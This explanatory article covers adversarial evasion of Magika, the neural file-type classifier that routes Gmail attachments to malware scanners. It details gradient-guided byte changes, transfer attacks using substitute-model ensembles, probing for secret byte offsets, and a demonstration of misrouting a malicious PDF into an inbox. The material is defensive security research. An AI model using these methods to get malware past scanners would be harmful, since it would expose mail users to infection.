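# Making It Harder to Fool the Classifiers That Decide Which Security Scanners Run

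## How a file-type classifier decides which malware scanner runs

Malware is software that acts against the owner of the device it runs on, for example by stealing card details, sending spam or mining cryptocurrency. Attackers often send it as an email attachment, so mail providers scan attachments before delivering them. The most capable scanners each analyse one type of file, such as PDF documents, Windows programs or scripts, and they are too slow for a large provider to run all of them on every file.

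A common approach is to put a small, fast classifier in front of the scanners. A classifier is a program, here a trained neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It is called a *gating classifier* when its output decides which detector examines an item, or whether any detector does. If the classifier makes an error, it can send a malicious file to a detector unsuited to it, which is called *misrouting*. The right detector then never runs, so its quality makes no difference.

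Magika, the file-type classifier Google uses in Gmail, is an unusually well-documented example. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked it with Gmail's permission, built a defence, and worked with Google engineers to deploy the defended version.

### An attachment's route through Gmail

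Classifying files before scanning them is useful mainly because it saves processor time. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that labels hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail and Google Drive. In bulk use, it needs 5.77 milliseconds of one processor's time per file, so 100 billion files a week keep roughly 950 processors busy. A scanner that needed one second per file, an illustrative figure, would occupy about 165,000 processors with the same load, and a provider has several such scanners. Specialised scanners are also more accurate on their own file types, so running a scanner for Windows programs on a PDF would gain little even if it took no processor time.

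Nasr and colleagues describe Gmail's pipeline as having three stages. When a PDF carrying newly written malicious code arrives, a fast signature matcher first checks it for obvious features of malware. Signatures are patterns that analysts have extracted from earlier samples, so new malware can get past this stage, and they assume that an attacker's file will. If no signature matches, file-type classifiers identify the file's type. One of these is Magika, which Gmail added alongside more traditional tools because it was more accurate on many important types, and Gmail came to depend on it for those types. A specialised scanner then runs, in this case one that looks for subtler PDF malware.

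Gmail's responses to the researchers' uploads suggest that it also applies rules to file names. The web interface rejects a file named sample.exe. A malicious file whose name ends in .pdf appears to go to the PDF scanner whatever label Magika gives it, so the label matters only if the attacker removes or changes the extension. Some recipients' devices will then be unable to select the right program to open the file.

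Suppose the attacker accepts that drawback. If Magika labels the nameless PDF correctly, the PDF scanner runs and catches it. If Magika labels it a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't especially able to find malicious code in PDFs, and Gmail may well deliver it.

### What Magika reads and what it returns

A file's extension doesn't prove its type, since anyone can change it. Older tools look for *magic bytes*, fixed sequences near the start of a file (a PDF typically begins with characters such as %PDF-1.5), and for other handwritten patterns. The standard tool is the `file` command, which dates from Bell Labs Unix more than fifty years ago. Handwritten patterns break easily. Fratantonio and colleagues found that `file` labelled a line of JavaScript as plain text, then labelled it correctly once they deleted the spaces around an equals sign. Google's *Magika AI powered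 fast and efficient file type identification* (2024) gives attackers' constant efforts to confuse such patterns as one reason to train a model instead.

Magika classifies a file by its content alone. It strips whitespace from both ends of the file, then takes 512 bytes from the start, 512 from the exact centre and 512 from the end, 1,536 in all. It pads short files. Magika therefore labels a 2 MB PDF from less than 0.1% of its bytes, always taken from the same places, and changing a byte anywhere else cannot change the label. The developers considered using longer slices, and more of them, but decided against the extra reading. Because the input size is fixed, the running time stays constant however large the file is.

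The network turns each byte into a vector of 128 numbers and joins the vectors four at a time, which makes 384 chunks of 512 numbers. Two layers of 256 units process the chunks, and a pooling step keeps the largest value that each unit produced across all of them. A single four-byte chunk with an extreme value can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the result. The last layer converts the pooled values into 113 probabilities that sum to 1, one for each file type in the published version.

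Magika reports the most probable file type among those whose probabilities clear their type's threshold. If none does, it returns a generic label, TXT or UNKNOWN. To set each threshold, the developers required 99% precision on a validation set and then chose the threshold that missed the fewest files of that type. They set a separate threshold for each type because the same probability can be more reliable for one type than another. For example, 0.80 was good evidence of HTML but poor evidence of PDF. The malicious PDF can therefore be misrouted if it looks like another type, or merely if it no longer looks enough like a PDF.

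On 1.2 million test files, Magika's average F1 score was 99%. F1 combines two measures. For the PDF type, *precision* is the share of files labelled PDF that really are PDFs, and *recall* is the share of real PDFs that get the label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test contains 10,000 PDFs, and a model correctly labels 9,900 of them but also labels 200 other files as PDFs. Its precision is 9,900 out of 10,100, or 98.0%, its recall is 99.0%, and its F1 is 98.5%.

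Fratantonio and colleagues got the 99% by computing F1 for each type and averaging over the types. An obscure archive format therefore counts as much as PDF, and the figure does not measure the share of Gmail attachments that Magika labels correctly. The best older tool averaged 88% on the types it supported, and most of Magika's gain over such tools is in text formats. `file` already scored 100% on PDF, as Magika does. The best earlier score on VBA, the macro language of Microsoft Office documents, was 51%, compared with 99% for Magika.

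The test files came from GitHub and from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines. The developers discarded every VirusTotal sample that an engine had flagged as malicious, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it makes the 99% figure weak evidence about the files that a malware gate exists to catch.

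### Speed, use and later versions

Of the tools compared, only `file` was faster than Magika in bulk, at 0.75 milliseconds per file. Magika's weights take up about 1 MB, and it needs no graphics processor. But Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, report that at the security company CrowdStrike it took close to 4 milliseconds per file, even with several processors. They wanted a classifier that could run in the background on client machines, where a delay of more than a few milliseconds tempts people to switch the protection off. Their model handles only text formats such as source code, but on those it ran almost four times as fast as Magika 1.0.1, with an average F1 8% higher.

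Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that, in Gmail, Magika sends Microsoft Office scanners several million files a day that they would not have received under older type detection or file extensions. According to Google's *Magika* page on GitHub, the company also routes files this way for Drive and for Safe Browsing, its service that warns people about dangerous sites and downloads.

The public version of Magika has kept changing. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a version with an engine rewritten in Rust that recognizes more than 200 file types and processes nearly 1,000 files per second on a laptop. The *magika* page on piwheels lists version 1.0.2 in February 2026 and 1.0.3 in May, and the one on pepy.tech lists a release candidate for version 2.0 dated 19 November 2026.

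Newer models also read different bytes. Hex's *Magika*, an Elixir port of a recent public model, reads 1,024 bytes from each end of the file and none from the middle. The source code of Google's *magika 1.1.0* likewise has only a beginning and an end segment. Nasr and colleagues attacked the model that reads 1,536 bytes and recognizes 113 file types, so their figures apply to that model. Only new measurements would show how easily the newer public models can be fooled.

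### Choosing a detector, or choosing whether to look

Gmail uses Magika to choose among detectors. VirusTotal runs Magika on every submission and can use the label to decide which files go on to Code Insight, a feature that uses a generative AI model to analyse code for signs of malice. If Magika fails to recognise a script written in PowerShell, the Windows command language, the script may not get this analysis.

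A gate that chooses which scanner runs fails differently from one that decides whether a file needs further examination. When the first kind mislabels a PDF, the file still goes through a scanner. The attacker can aim for many wrong labels, but some of them may lead to a scanner that catches the file anyway. With the second kind, the attacker has to get one specific answer, that the file needs no further examination, and no later step can correct the mistake.

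A single deployment can do both jobs. Office documents that Gmail's older type detection failed to recognise got no Office scan at all. Sometimes the label alone decides the outcome, with no later detector involved. Gmail can use Magika to enforce its ban on executable attachments, and Nandan and colleagues describe security software that blocks the upload of files in a company's own programming languages.

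### The PDF under attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. For the malicious PDF, an attacker changes bytes until Magika labels the file as something other than a PDF, while keeping it a valid PDF with working malicious code. PDF files can contain comments, which PDF readers ignore, so an attacker can rewrite them without breaking the file or its malicious code.

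The attacker tries to change a file x into a file x′ that the classifier f labels differently, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x), while changing at most k bytes. This limit k is the *perturbation budget*. The *attack success rate* is the share of altered files that the target model misclassifies at a given budget. If an attacker alters 200 PDFs by up to 8 bytes each and the model mislabels 50 of them, the rate at k = 8 is 25%. Nasr and colleagues reached a 90% success rate against the undefended Magika on common formats with 13 bytes.

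An attacker can find the right bytes most easily in a *white-box attack*, which uses the target model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. With these, the attacker can calculate which changes to the PDF will do most to push the classifier away from the correct label. Getting the parameters normally requires a leak or a break-in, but in this case an attacker could download them because Google had published Magika and Gmail used the same parameters.

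If the parameters are secret, the attacker can alter the PDF to fool another model, called a *substitute model*, and hope that the same changes also fool Gmail's. This is a *transfer attack*. The substitute can be the public Magika, or the attacker can train several substitutes on similar files, since GitHub and VirusTotal are open to others too. Gmail's model no longer matches the public release, so an outsider now has to either use a transfer attack or send Gmail many test files and watch what happens to them.

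*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on files that nobody has tampered with, and defences often reduce it. Even if a defence foiled every altered PDF, mislabelling one ordinary file in ten would mean 10 billion errors for every 100 billion ordinary files. Fratantonio and colleagues measured Magika's clean accuracy at 99.19%, averaged over ten parts of their test set, which leaves very little room for a defence to lower it.

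After more than a decade of trying, nobody knows how to build a classifier that cannot be fooled, and Magika's developers warned in their paper that it was potentially open to evasion. Nasr and colleagues therefore aimed only to make the classifier hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. Getting the wrong label for a malicious PDF should take at least as much work as hiding its malicious code from the PDF scanner. The better the scanner is, the harder the classifier must be to fool, because attackers will target whichever is easier to evade. The two are hard to compare, though, because Nasr and colleagues count the bytes an attacker must change to fool Magika but give no matching measure of the effort needed to evade the scanner.

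## How few bytes mislead an undefended classifier, and what that count measures

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, and an attacker can replace each of them with any of 255 other values, which gives 391,680 possible one-byte changes. At Magika's bulk speed of 5.77 milliseconds per file, one processor could try them all in about 38 minutes. Trying every pair of changes would take about 14 years, and changing two bytes is often not enough to mislead the model. An attacker who has the model's parameters can skip almost all of this work by calculating which changes are most likely to help.

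### How gradients narrow the search

The calculation starts from the *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For the malicious PDF, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that Magika assigns to the PDF label. When p is 0.98 the loss is 0.02, and when p is 0.10 it is 2.30. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker changes the file to raise it.

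The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Bytes need extra care here, because they are symbols and not quantities, and the letter B isn't slightly more of anything than the letter A. Magika therefore converts each byte into a row of zeros with a single one in it, whose place marks the byte's value. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out how to use gradients on inputs of this kind. Changing a byte from a to b moves the one from place a to place b, so to a first approximation

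change in loss ≈ slope at b − slope at a.

The attacker runs the classifier forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get every slope. Estimating the effect of all 391,680 changes then takes only subtraction. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the method on a classifier of news stories. In a story about the Soweto township's birthday, they changed the last letter of "mood" to a P. This changed the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence.

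The estimates are rough because the slopes change as the input changes. Suppose the PDF's loss is 0.02 and the estimated increase from one swap is 1.2. The probability of the PDF label should then fall from 0.98 to about 0.30, but it may still be 0.60 when the attacker runs the classifier on the changed file. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 for adding misleading text to a language model's prompt. It uses the slopes only to shortlist swaps. The attacker runs the classifier on each shortlisted version of the file, keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, recalculates the slopes and repeats.

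The search is greedy, so it makes the best single change at each step, even if another would combine better with later ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by tracking several partly altered versions at once. A greedy search therefore finds a number of bytes that is enough to fool the classifier, but a better search might need fewer. Showing that no smaller change would work requires a proof, which certified defences try to provide.

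### Five bytes when the file need not work

Nasr and colleagues rebuilt Magika with its published parameters and checked that their copy behaved like the original. They then attacked 1,130 files, ten chosen at random from each of the 113 types in Magika's test set. At first they ignored whether an altered file would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel 90% of the files. Fewer than three bytes were enough for over half of the binary files, and ten were enough for nearly all.

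Magika's pooling step, which keeps only the largest values, may help explain why so few bytes suffice. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) discuss the same feature in MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from raw bytes. Altered bytes can sit almost anywhere in MalConv's input if they produce larger values than the genuine content. All the attacks they tried worked well on MalConv, but only those that shifted the file's content along worked on a network that kept more information about where things occur in the file. This makes pooling a plausible but unproven cause of Magika's weakness.

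The 90% figure, like Magika's F1 score, is an average that weights every file type equally. Each type has ten files, so a single file changes its type's rate by ten percentage points. Magika's developers filtered the test set in a way that probably left few malware files, so the experiment measured how easily an attacker can get ordinary files mislabelled. It may be easier or harder to do this with malware.

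Any wrong label counted as a success. A Word document that Magika labels as an Excel workbook would count, even though both might go to the same Office scanner. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a paper on Windows malware detectors, distinguishes such *untargeted* attacks from *targeted* ones, which require one particular wrong answer and which it calls more demanding. Someone trying to get a malicious PDF through Gmail faces a task between the two, because only some wrong labels would send the file to a scanner that misses the malicious code.

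### Thirteen bytes when the format must survive

Many of the bytes that Magika reads are essential to the file. An operating system may not open a PDF if its first characters are wrong. Other bytes give the sizes and positions of parts of the file, and some formats include checksums, which are calculated from the content and let programs detect damage. When Fratantonio and colleagues released Magika, they wrote that it might be "non-trivial" to add noise automatically while keeping a file readable by the program meant to open it.

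Most formats have *blind spots*, bytes that anyone can change without affecting what the file does. Every Windows program, for example, begins with a header that Microsoft has kept for compatibility with DOS, its operating system from the 1980s. According to Demetrio and colleagues, modern Windows needs only the header's two-byte marker and its four-byte pointer to the real header.

Nasr and colleagues found that the number of bytes an attacker can control depends on the file format. Programs that read archives such as ZIP can find the archive even if it starts partway into the file, so an attacker can typically control all of the first 2,048 bytes. Most program, document and media formats allow comments or extra descriptive data, which typically lets an attacker control at least 2,000 of those bytes. Magika reads only the first 512, but if at most 48 are off limits, the attacker still controls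 at least 464 of them. In a few formats, the attacker can control only small, scattered parts of the file, such as obsolete fields and section names. Even so, an attacker can control more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes in the vast majority of common binary formats.

To measure how much the freedom to change a file's bytes helps an attacker, Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word's DOCX, Excel's XLSX, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. For each format, they wrote a procedure that turned a file into an equivalent version and listed the bytes that were free to change. The search could change only those bytes. It succeeded on 90% of files with 13 changes, and on every file in all seven formats with more. Office documents needed the most changes.

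The rise from five bytes to 13 doesn't measure exactly how many extra bytes it takes to keep a file valid, because the smaller figure averages over 113 types and the larger covers seven. The 13 also appears to leave out any bytes that the preparatory step added. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), another study of Windows malware, describes the field's usual convention of counting inserted bytes as well as modified ones. If the preparation adds a 400-byte comment to a PDF and the search then changes 13 bytes inside that comment, the count under this convention is at least 400.

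Thirteen bytes are 0.85% of the 1,536 that Magika reads. They are only 0.00065% of a 2 MB PDF, a more alarming figure that mostly reflects how little of the file Magika reads. Changing 13 bytes of that PDF at random would have only about a 1% chance of altering any that Magika reads. The share of the input better indicates how sensitive the network is, and by that measure Magika is not unusual. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes an attack that added up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious programs. That is almost 770 times as many bytes as the attack on Magika used, but still less than 1% of the million bytes the detector could take in. Bytes chosen with gradients often fooled that detector, while random bytes had little effect. Demetrio and colleagues needed to alter roughly 2% of the input to evade most of the malware detectors they tested.

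The attacker's knowledge also affects the share. In *MiniMal*, Li and colleagues (2025) fooled malware detectors more than 98% of the time while seeing only the detectors' verdicts. They describe the attack as making minimal changes but report only that its perturbation rates are below 40%, which is 9 to 11 times lower than those of earlier methods. The gap between 40% and the 0.85% for Magika doesn't show that those detectors are stronger, because only Nasr and colleagues had the parameters of the model they attacked.

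### A malicious PDF sent through Gmail

Misleading Magika is only one step towards getting malware delivered. To test the full attack, Nasr and colleagues took a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners had failed to detect, so that Gmail's signature matcher was unlikely to stop it. They removed the .pdf extension so that Magika's label would matter, modified the file to mislead traditional type-detection tools such as `file`, and changed further bytes until Magika no longer labelled it a PDF. Gmail then delivered it to a second account the researchers controlled.

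The recipient still had to open a file with no extension. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened it correctly in its PDF viewer, because Ubuntu chooses a program using different logic from Gmail's file-type detection. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back.

The test showed that a malicious file could reach an inbox this way while Gmail used the same parameters as the public Magika, but not how often this would happen. The 90% success rate applies to Magika's labels, and nothing suggests that Gmail would have delivered 90% of malicious files altered in 13 places. Nasr and colleagues say that without the changes the right scanner would have received the file and detected it. But they do not compare delivery rates for altered and unaltered files, so their result does not separate the effect of the bytes aimed at Magika from that of the missing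 extension or the changes aimed at other tools.

### Why count bytes at all?

Limits on the size of a change make most sense for images and text. People decide what a picture shows, so an altered photograph of a cat counts as an adversarial example only if they still see a cat. People also often look at the same picture as the machine and would notice heavy alterations. Neither reason applies to the PDF, because its actions make it malicious and the victim will never see the altered comment, whether the attacker changed 10 bytes or 1,000. Malware authors also routinely make large changes. In *polymorphic* malware, they use encryption or rewritten code to make each copy look different while it does the same thing.

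Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, used malware as an example to argue that much of the research on small changes to a classifier's input had little to do with security. They found it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a file picked at random. A malware author can choose which file to start from and make any change that leaves the malware working. In their best-known comparison, an attacker could design subtle stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but could more easily knock the sign over.

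The objection about starting points applies to the Magika experiment, which drew its files at random. A real attacker could start from whichever malicious PDF is easiest to mislabel, or write one with Magika in mind. Nasr and colleagues accept that this could make evasion easier, but reply that writing malware and fooling neural networks take different skills, so it is realistic to assume that one person finishes the malware before another tries to disguise it. That seems reasonable, but the second person could still ask for several versions and use the one that needs the fewest changes.

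Nasr and colleagues also accept most of the case against counting bytes, but they count them anyway for two reasons. First, earlier work on malware found that detectors are easier to evade when the attacker changes a larger fraction of the file, so a classifier that a tiny change can fool must be very fragile. Second, a count lets them compare different defences on the same scale. They used the same 1,130 files in all their experiments, which makes the five-byte result a closer baseline for their defences than the 13-byte one.

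Failing after five changed bytes is strong evidence that the undefended Magika is fragile. The count is less informative once a defence raises it, because an attacker can easily change more bytes as long as the file has enough free to change. If a defence raised the requirement for a PDF from 13 bytes to 100, an attacker would still have plenty, with 464 free bytes at the start of the file alone. The same defence might stop the attack completely in a format with free bytes in only a few scattered places.

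An attack can require many changes and still take little effort. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, attacked DREBIN, an Android malware classifier that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They also attacked a hardened version that spreads its reliance across more of these features, so that an attacker has to alter more of them. Their program evaded both classifiers by copying pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, taking a few minutes per app on average. The hardening increased the number of features that had to change, but the program made the changes automatically, so the attacker had little extra work.

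### Costs that the count leaves out

Expertise is probably the largest part of an attack's difficulty that the 13-byte figure leaves out. Fratantonio and colleagues were right that keeping files usable takes work, but Nasr and colleagues did that work before the search began, when they wrote a procedure for each format. Writing the procedures required detailed knowledge of how each kind of file is built. Once a procedure exists, an attacker can reuse it on any number of files, so the first altered PDF takes far more work than the thousandth, even though both may differ from their prepared versions by 13 bytes.

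Computing power matters much less when the attacker has the parameters. Nasr and colleagues found that testing more candidates at each step improved their attack, but going beyond 8,192 helped little. At 5.77 milliseconds each, 8,192 candidates take one processor about 47 seconds, so 13 such steps would take around ten minutes. An attacker who doesn't have the parameters may need to train substitute models first, which takes far more computation.

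Such an attacker could instead send test files to Gmail, but *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a flagged query can lead a provider to slow down or suspend the sender's account. Researchers had usually counted all queries alike, whether or not they were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to avoid being caught and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some of the new attacks needed many more queries in total. That still left a few hundred flagged queries, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, considers plenty to alert a defender. An attacker with a copy of the model can do all the testing in private and send Gmail only the finished file. Two attackers could therefore end up with the same 13 altered bytes,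 one after no flagged queries and the other after hundreds.

Altering a program to fool a classifier can also break the program. *Learning to Look Benign* separates three outcomes for an altered program: it may satisfy the format's rules but fail to run, run but no longer do anything malicious, or keep working in full. Only the last is useful to an attacker. Nasr and colleagues designed their changes to preserve what each file did. They confirmed that the malicious code still worked in the files used for the Gmail demonstration, but did not confirm this for the others. Their success rates for the seven formats could therefore include files that Magika mislabels but that would no longer harm anyone.

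Other studies handle this differently, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Li and colleagues ran their altered malware in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for watching what a program does, and found that all of it still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on a simulated phone, a basic check that could not cover everything an app does. Their success rates also exclude apps on which their copying software crashed. They blamed the crashes on bugs in a research prototype rather than the attack, but an attacker using the same software would still have failed on those apps.

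Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers should model threats in terms of cost, because real attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Nasr and colleagues present Magika as a case in which gradients are worth using. The usual alternative, hiding the malicious code from the PDF scanner itself, is laborious. Ten minutes of computing is much easier for an attacker who already has a procedure for finding a PDF's free bytes. In Gmail, though, the missing extension creates another difficulty for the attacker.

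## Keeping the deployed model different from the public one

The attack on Gmail depended on Gmail running the same Magika that anyone could download. Google could remove this advantage for attackers by retraining the network and keeping the new parameters secret. Nasr and colleagues tested this and three other, more elaborate ways to make the private model differ from the public one. All four make attacks less successful when the attacker has a single substitute model, but an attacker who trains many substitutes can recover much or nearly all of the lost success.

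### What the attacker knows and lacks

In these tests, the attacker doesn't know the deployed model's parameters, the exact files Google trained it on, or any random or secret value the defender chose. The attacker knows everything else, including which defence is in use and the architecture and training code, which come from the public release. To simulate this attacker, Nasr and colleagues trained substitute models on 20 million files that they collected from GitHub and VirusTotal, following the method in Magika's paper.

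They compare the arrangement to secret-key cryptography, where the method can be public as long as the key stays hidden. An attacker may eventually learn which defence a provider uses, so a defence that works only while it is secret is of little use.

Even a much weaker attacker can defeat a secret model. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who cannot train a network and can only download other people's. They tried 24 public models with 11 attack methods on an image classifier whose parameters the attacker never saw. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Its accuracy fell to 0% under the most effective combination of public model and attack method.

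### Why an attack carries over

Two networks that learn the same task from similar files tend to rely on some of the same cues. If both treat a certain sequence of bytes as evidence of a PDF, removing it will lower the PDF probability in both. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of an attack's effect should transfer from one model to another.

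Call the gradient of the target's loss g and the gradient of the substitute's loss ĝ. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δ · g, the sum of each part of the change multiplied by the matching slope. An attacker who knows g gets the largest rise by moving in the direction of g. An attacker who knows only ĝ moves the same distance in the direction of ĝ instead. Dividing the second rise by the first gives

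share of the effect that transfers = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| |g|),

where |g| is the length of g. The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose a white-box change raises the loss on the malicious PDF from 0.02 to 2.02, which lowers the PDF probability from 0.98 to 0.13. If the cosine is 0.3, the transferred change raises the loss by only 0.6. The probability falls to 0.54, so the file probably keeps its PDF label.

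Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, among other data. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the substitute on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. Substitutes whose gradients aligned more closely with the target's produced more successful attacks. Simpler substitutes also tended to work better, because their loss varied less from one training set to another.

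The formula is only a rough guide for Magika because it assumes small changes in any direction, whereas an attacker replaces whole bytes and needs only a few good replacements. Two models could respond the same way to the 13 one-byte changes that matter even if they respond differently to most of the 391,680 possible ones.

### Retraining with another seed

Training a network involves random choices, which a computer generates from a starting number called a *seed*. For Magika, the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training files. Training with a new seed produces a network with different parameters that performs about equally well. This defence takes the least effort of the four, since the defender only has to run the existing training code again.

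Nasr and colleagues attacked one such network and tried the altered files on another. With 10 bytes changed, 35% of the files fooled the second network. They compare this with the white-box attack's 90% success rate, but that attack changed only five bytes. With 10, it succeeded on nearly every file. Retraining therefore stops roughly two-thirds of the files with 10 altered bytes from fooling the network.

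The protection also depends on the strength of the attack. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured transfer as the accuracy a model loses to transferred adversarial examples divided by the accuracy it loses to white-box ones. For two separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, the ratio was 0.17 when the attack took a single step along the gradient and 0.66 when it took ten smaller steps.

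An attacker also doesn't have to succeed on the first try. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance, three versions of a malicious PDF, each made with a different substitute, would have a 73% chance of fooling the target at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance is lower. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two similarly trained substitutes using 100 target models. For about 80% of the adversarial examples, the result was the same whichever substitute the attacker used. A second substitute changes the result often enough to be useful, but making one file that fools many substitutes at once works much better.

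### Attacking the average of many substitutes

With N substitutes f₁ to f_N, the attacker raises their average loss on the altered file x′, whose correct label is y:

average loss = (1/N) × [loss(f₁(x′), y) + … + loss(f_N(x′), y)].

The greedy search works as before, except that the attacker runs all N substitutes and uses their average loss. A group of models attacked together like this is an *ensemble*.

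A simplified model shows why this helps. Treat each network's gradient as the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part peculiar to that network, with the peculiar parts pointing in unrelated directions. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the peculiar parts mostly cancel. If the peculiar part's squared length is r times that of the shared part, the cosine between the ensemble's gradient and the target's is

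1 / √[(1 + r)(1 + r/N)].

With r = 3, one substitute gives a cosine of 0.25, ten give 0.44 and a hundred give 0.49. The cosine cannot exceed 0.50 however many substitutes the attacker uses, because part of the target is unique to it and the attacker cannot learn that part from other networks. But half of the white-box effect may be enough to change a label, particularly if the attacker can use a few more bytes.

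In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare substitutes to training data. Tuning an attack on more substitutes makes it work better against a new model, much as training a model on more examples improves its performance on new ones. They proved that the gap between the attack they find and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of substitutes, provided that the substitutes are random draws from the same population as the target. In their experiments with 1 to 64 image classifiers of many designs, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of substitutes doubled. These classifiers do not strictly meet the proof's condition, but copies of Magika that differ only in their seeds come closer to it.

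The rates are hard to apply to Magika because Liu and colleagues required one particular wrong label and altered every pixel slightly. They also found that averaging gradients can fail with large ensembles, because the gradients of very different models can cancel almost completely and stall the search. They recommend searching for weaknesses that all the substitutes share. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes such a method and reports that shared weaknesses tend to appear in unseen models too. Nasr and colleagues used plain averaging and still gained from adding substitutes. Their search may avoid the stall because it uses gradients only to shortlist candidates and then measures the loss directly.

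When Nasr and colleagues attacked a retrained Magika with a handful of substitute models, they still had to change many bytes. As they trained more substitutes, the number of bytes fell sharply, and the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the target. Retraining with a new seed therefore adds some computing time for the attacker but gives little lasting protection.

### Changing the architecture

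The defender can also give the private model a different structure from the public one. An attacker who has only the public model then succeeds notably less often than against a retrained copy with the same structure.

Experiments with images suggest that this benefit varies. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues found a transfer ratio of 0.66 between separately trained networks of the same design. The ratio fell to about 0.45 when the substitute used either of two quite different designs, but rose to 0.72 with a third. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, all three designs reduced the ratio from 0.74 to between 0.28 and 0.35. A defender therefore has to measure how much a new architecture reduces transfer.

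An attacker can respond by training substitute models with many different structures. Nasr and colleagues randomly varied three features of Magika. They used one to four convolutional layers, which look for patterns in short stretches of the input, let each pattern span 8 to 16 positions, and used one to four fully connected layers, which combine the results. They kept only networks that reached at least 95% accuracy. As the ensemble of these networks grew larger and more varied, more of its attacks transferred.

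If every convolutional layer in a network has the same span, those ranges allow only 144 combinations, not counting changes in layer width. A small network like Magika gives the defender few structures to choose from. Nasr and colleagues add that even a diverse ensemble cannot guarantee evasion if the defender has a lot of computing power. Such a defender could presumably use a structure outside the attacker's range, though the model must still run in a few milliseconds.

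### Moving the byte windows to secret offsets

In the third defence, the private model reads 1,536 bytes in three pieces, as the public one does, but the defender secretly chooses where each piece begins and how long it is. Nasr and colleagues moved the pieces by up to a few hundred bytes.

This can spoil an attack in two ways. First, some of the altered bytes may fall outside the new windows. If an attacker spreads 13 changes evenly over the first 512 bytes and the private model skips the first 200, about five have no effect. Second, Magika groups bytes in fours, so moving a window by one byte changes which bytes share a group, and the network receives the attacker's remaining changes in a different arrangement.

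With a single substitute, the mismatch lowered transfer significantly. Nasr and colleagues then trained ensembles of up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own randomly chosen offsets and lengths. The success rate rose with the size of the ensemble and eventually passed 90%.

The attacker didn't need to guess the secret exactly. Models with nearby windows read mostly the same bytes, so a change that fools thousands of substitutes will probably fool the deployed model too, even if the substitutes cover few of the possible combinations of windows. For example, if each of the three windows could start at any of 400 positions, 4,096 substitutes would cover less than 0.01% of the 64 million combinations. A guess at a cryptographic key, by contrast, is useless if it is wrong by one bit. That difference led Nasr and colleagues to the keyed input transformation they eventually deployed.

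The simplified model of gradients also suggests why an attacker needs more substitutes against this defence than against a new seed. When the networks differ more, r is larger, so it takes more substitutes to average out the parts of the gradient peculiar to each network, and the attack is weaker even at its limit. With r = 100, ten substitutes give a cosine of 0.03, a hundred give 0.07 and 4,096 give almost 0.10, which is the limit.

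Using 4,096 substitutes takes a lot of computation, but a serious attacker could do it. The 13-step search takes one processor about ten minutes with one model and 29 days with 4,096, but a thousand processors could finish the larger search in about 42 minutes. The attacker must also train the substitutes, but can then reuse them on any number of files. At about 1 MB each, they would all fit in 4 GB of storage.

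#### Probing for the offsets

An attacker can reduce this work by finding out roughly where the windows are. Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that the private model reads three windows, but not where they begin. The attacker sends the target probe files with the content shifted by different amounts, and uses the changes in the label to rule out some offsets. The attacker then trains new substitutes with the remaining offsets and repeats the ensemble attack on them.

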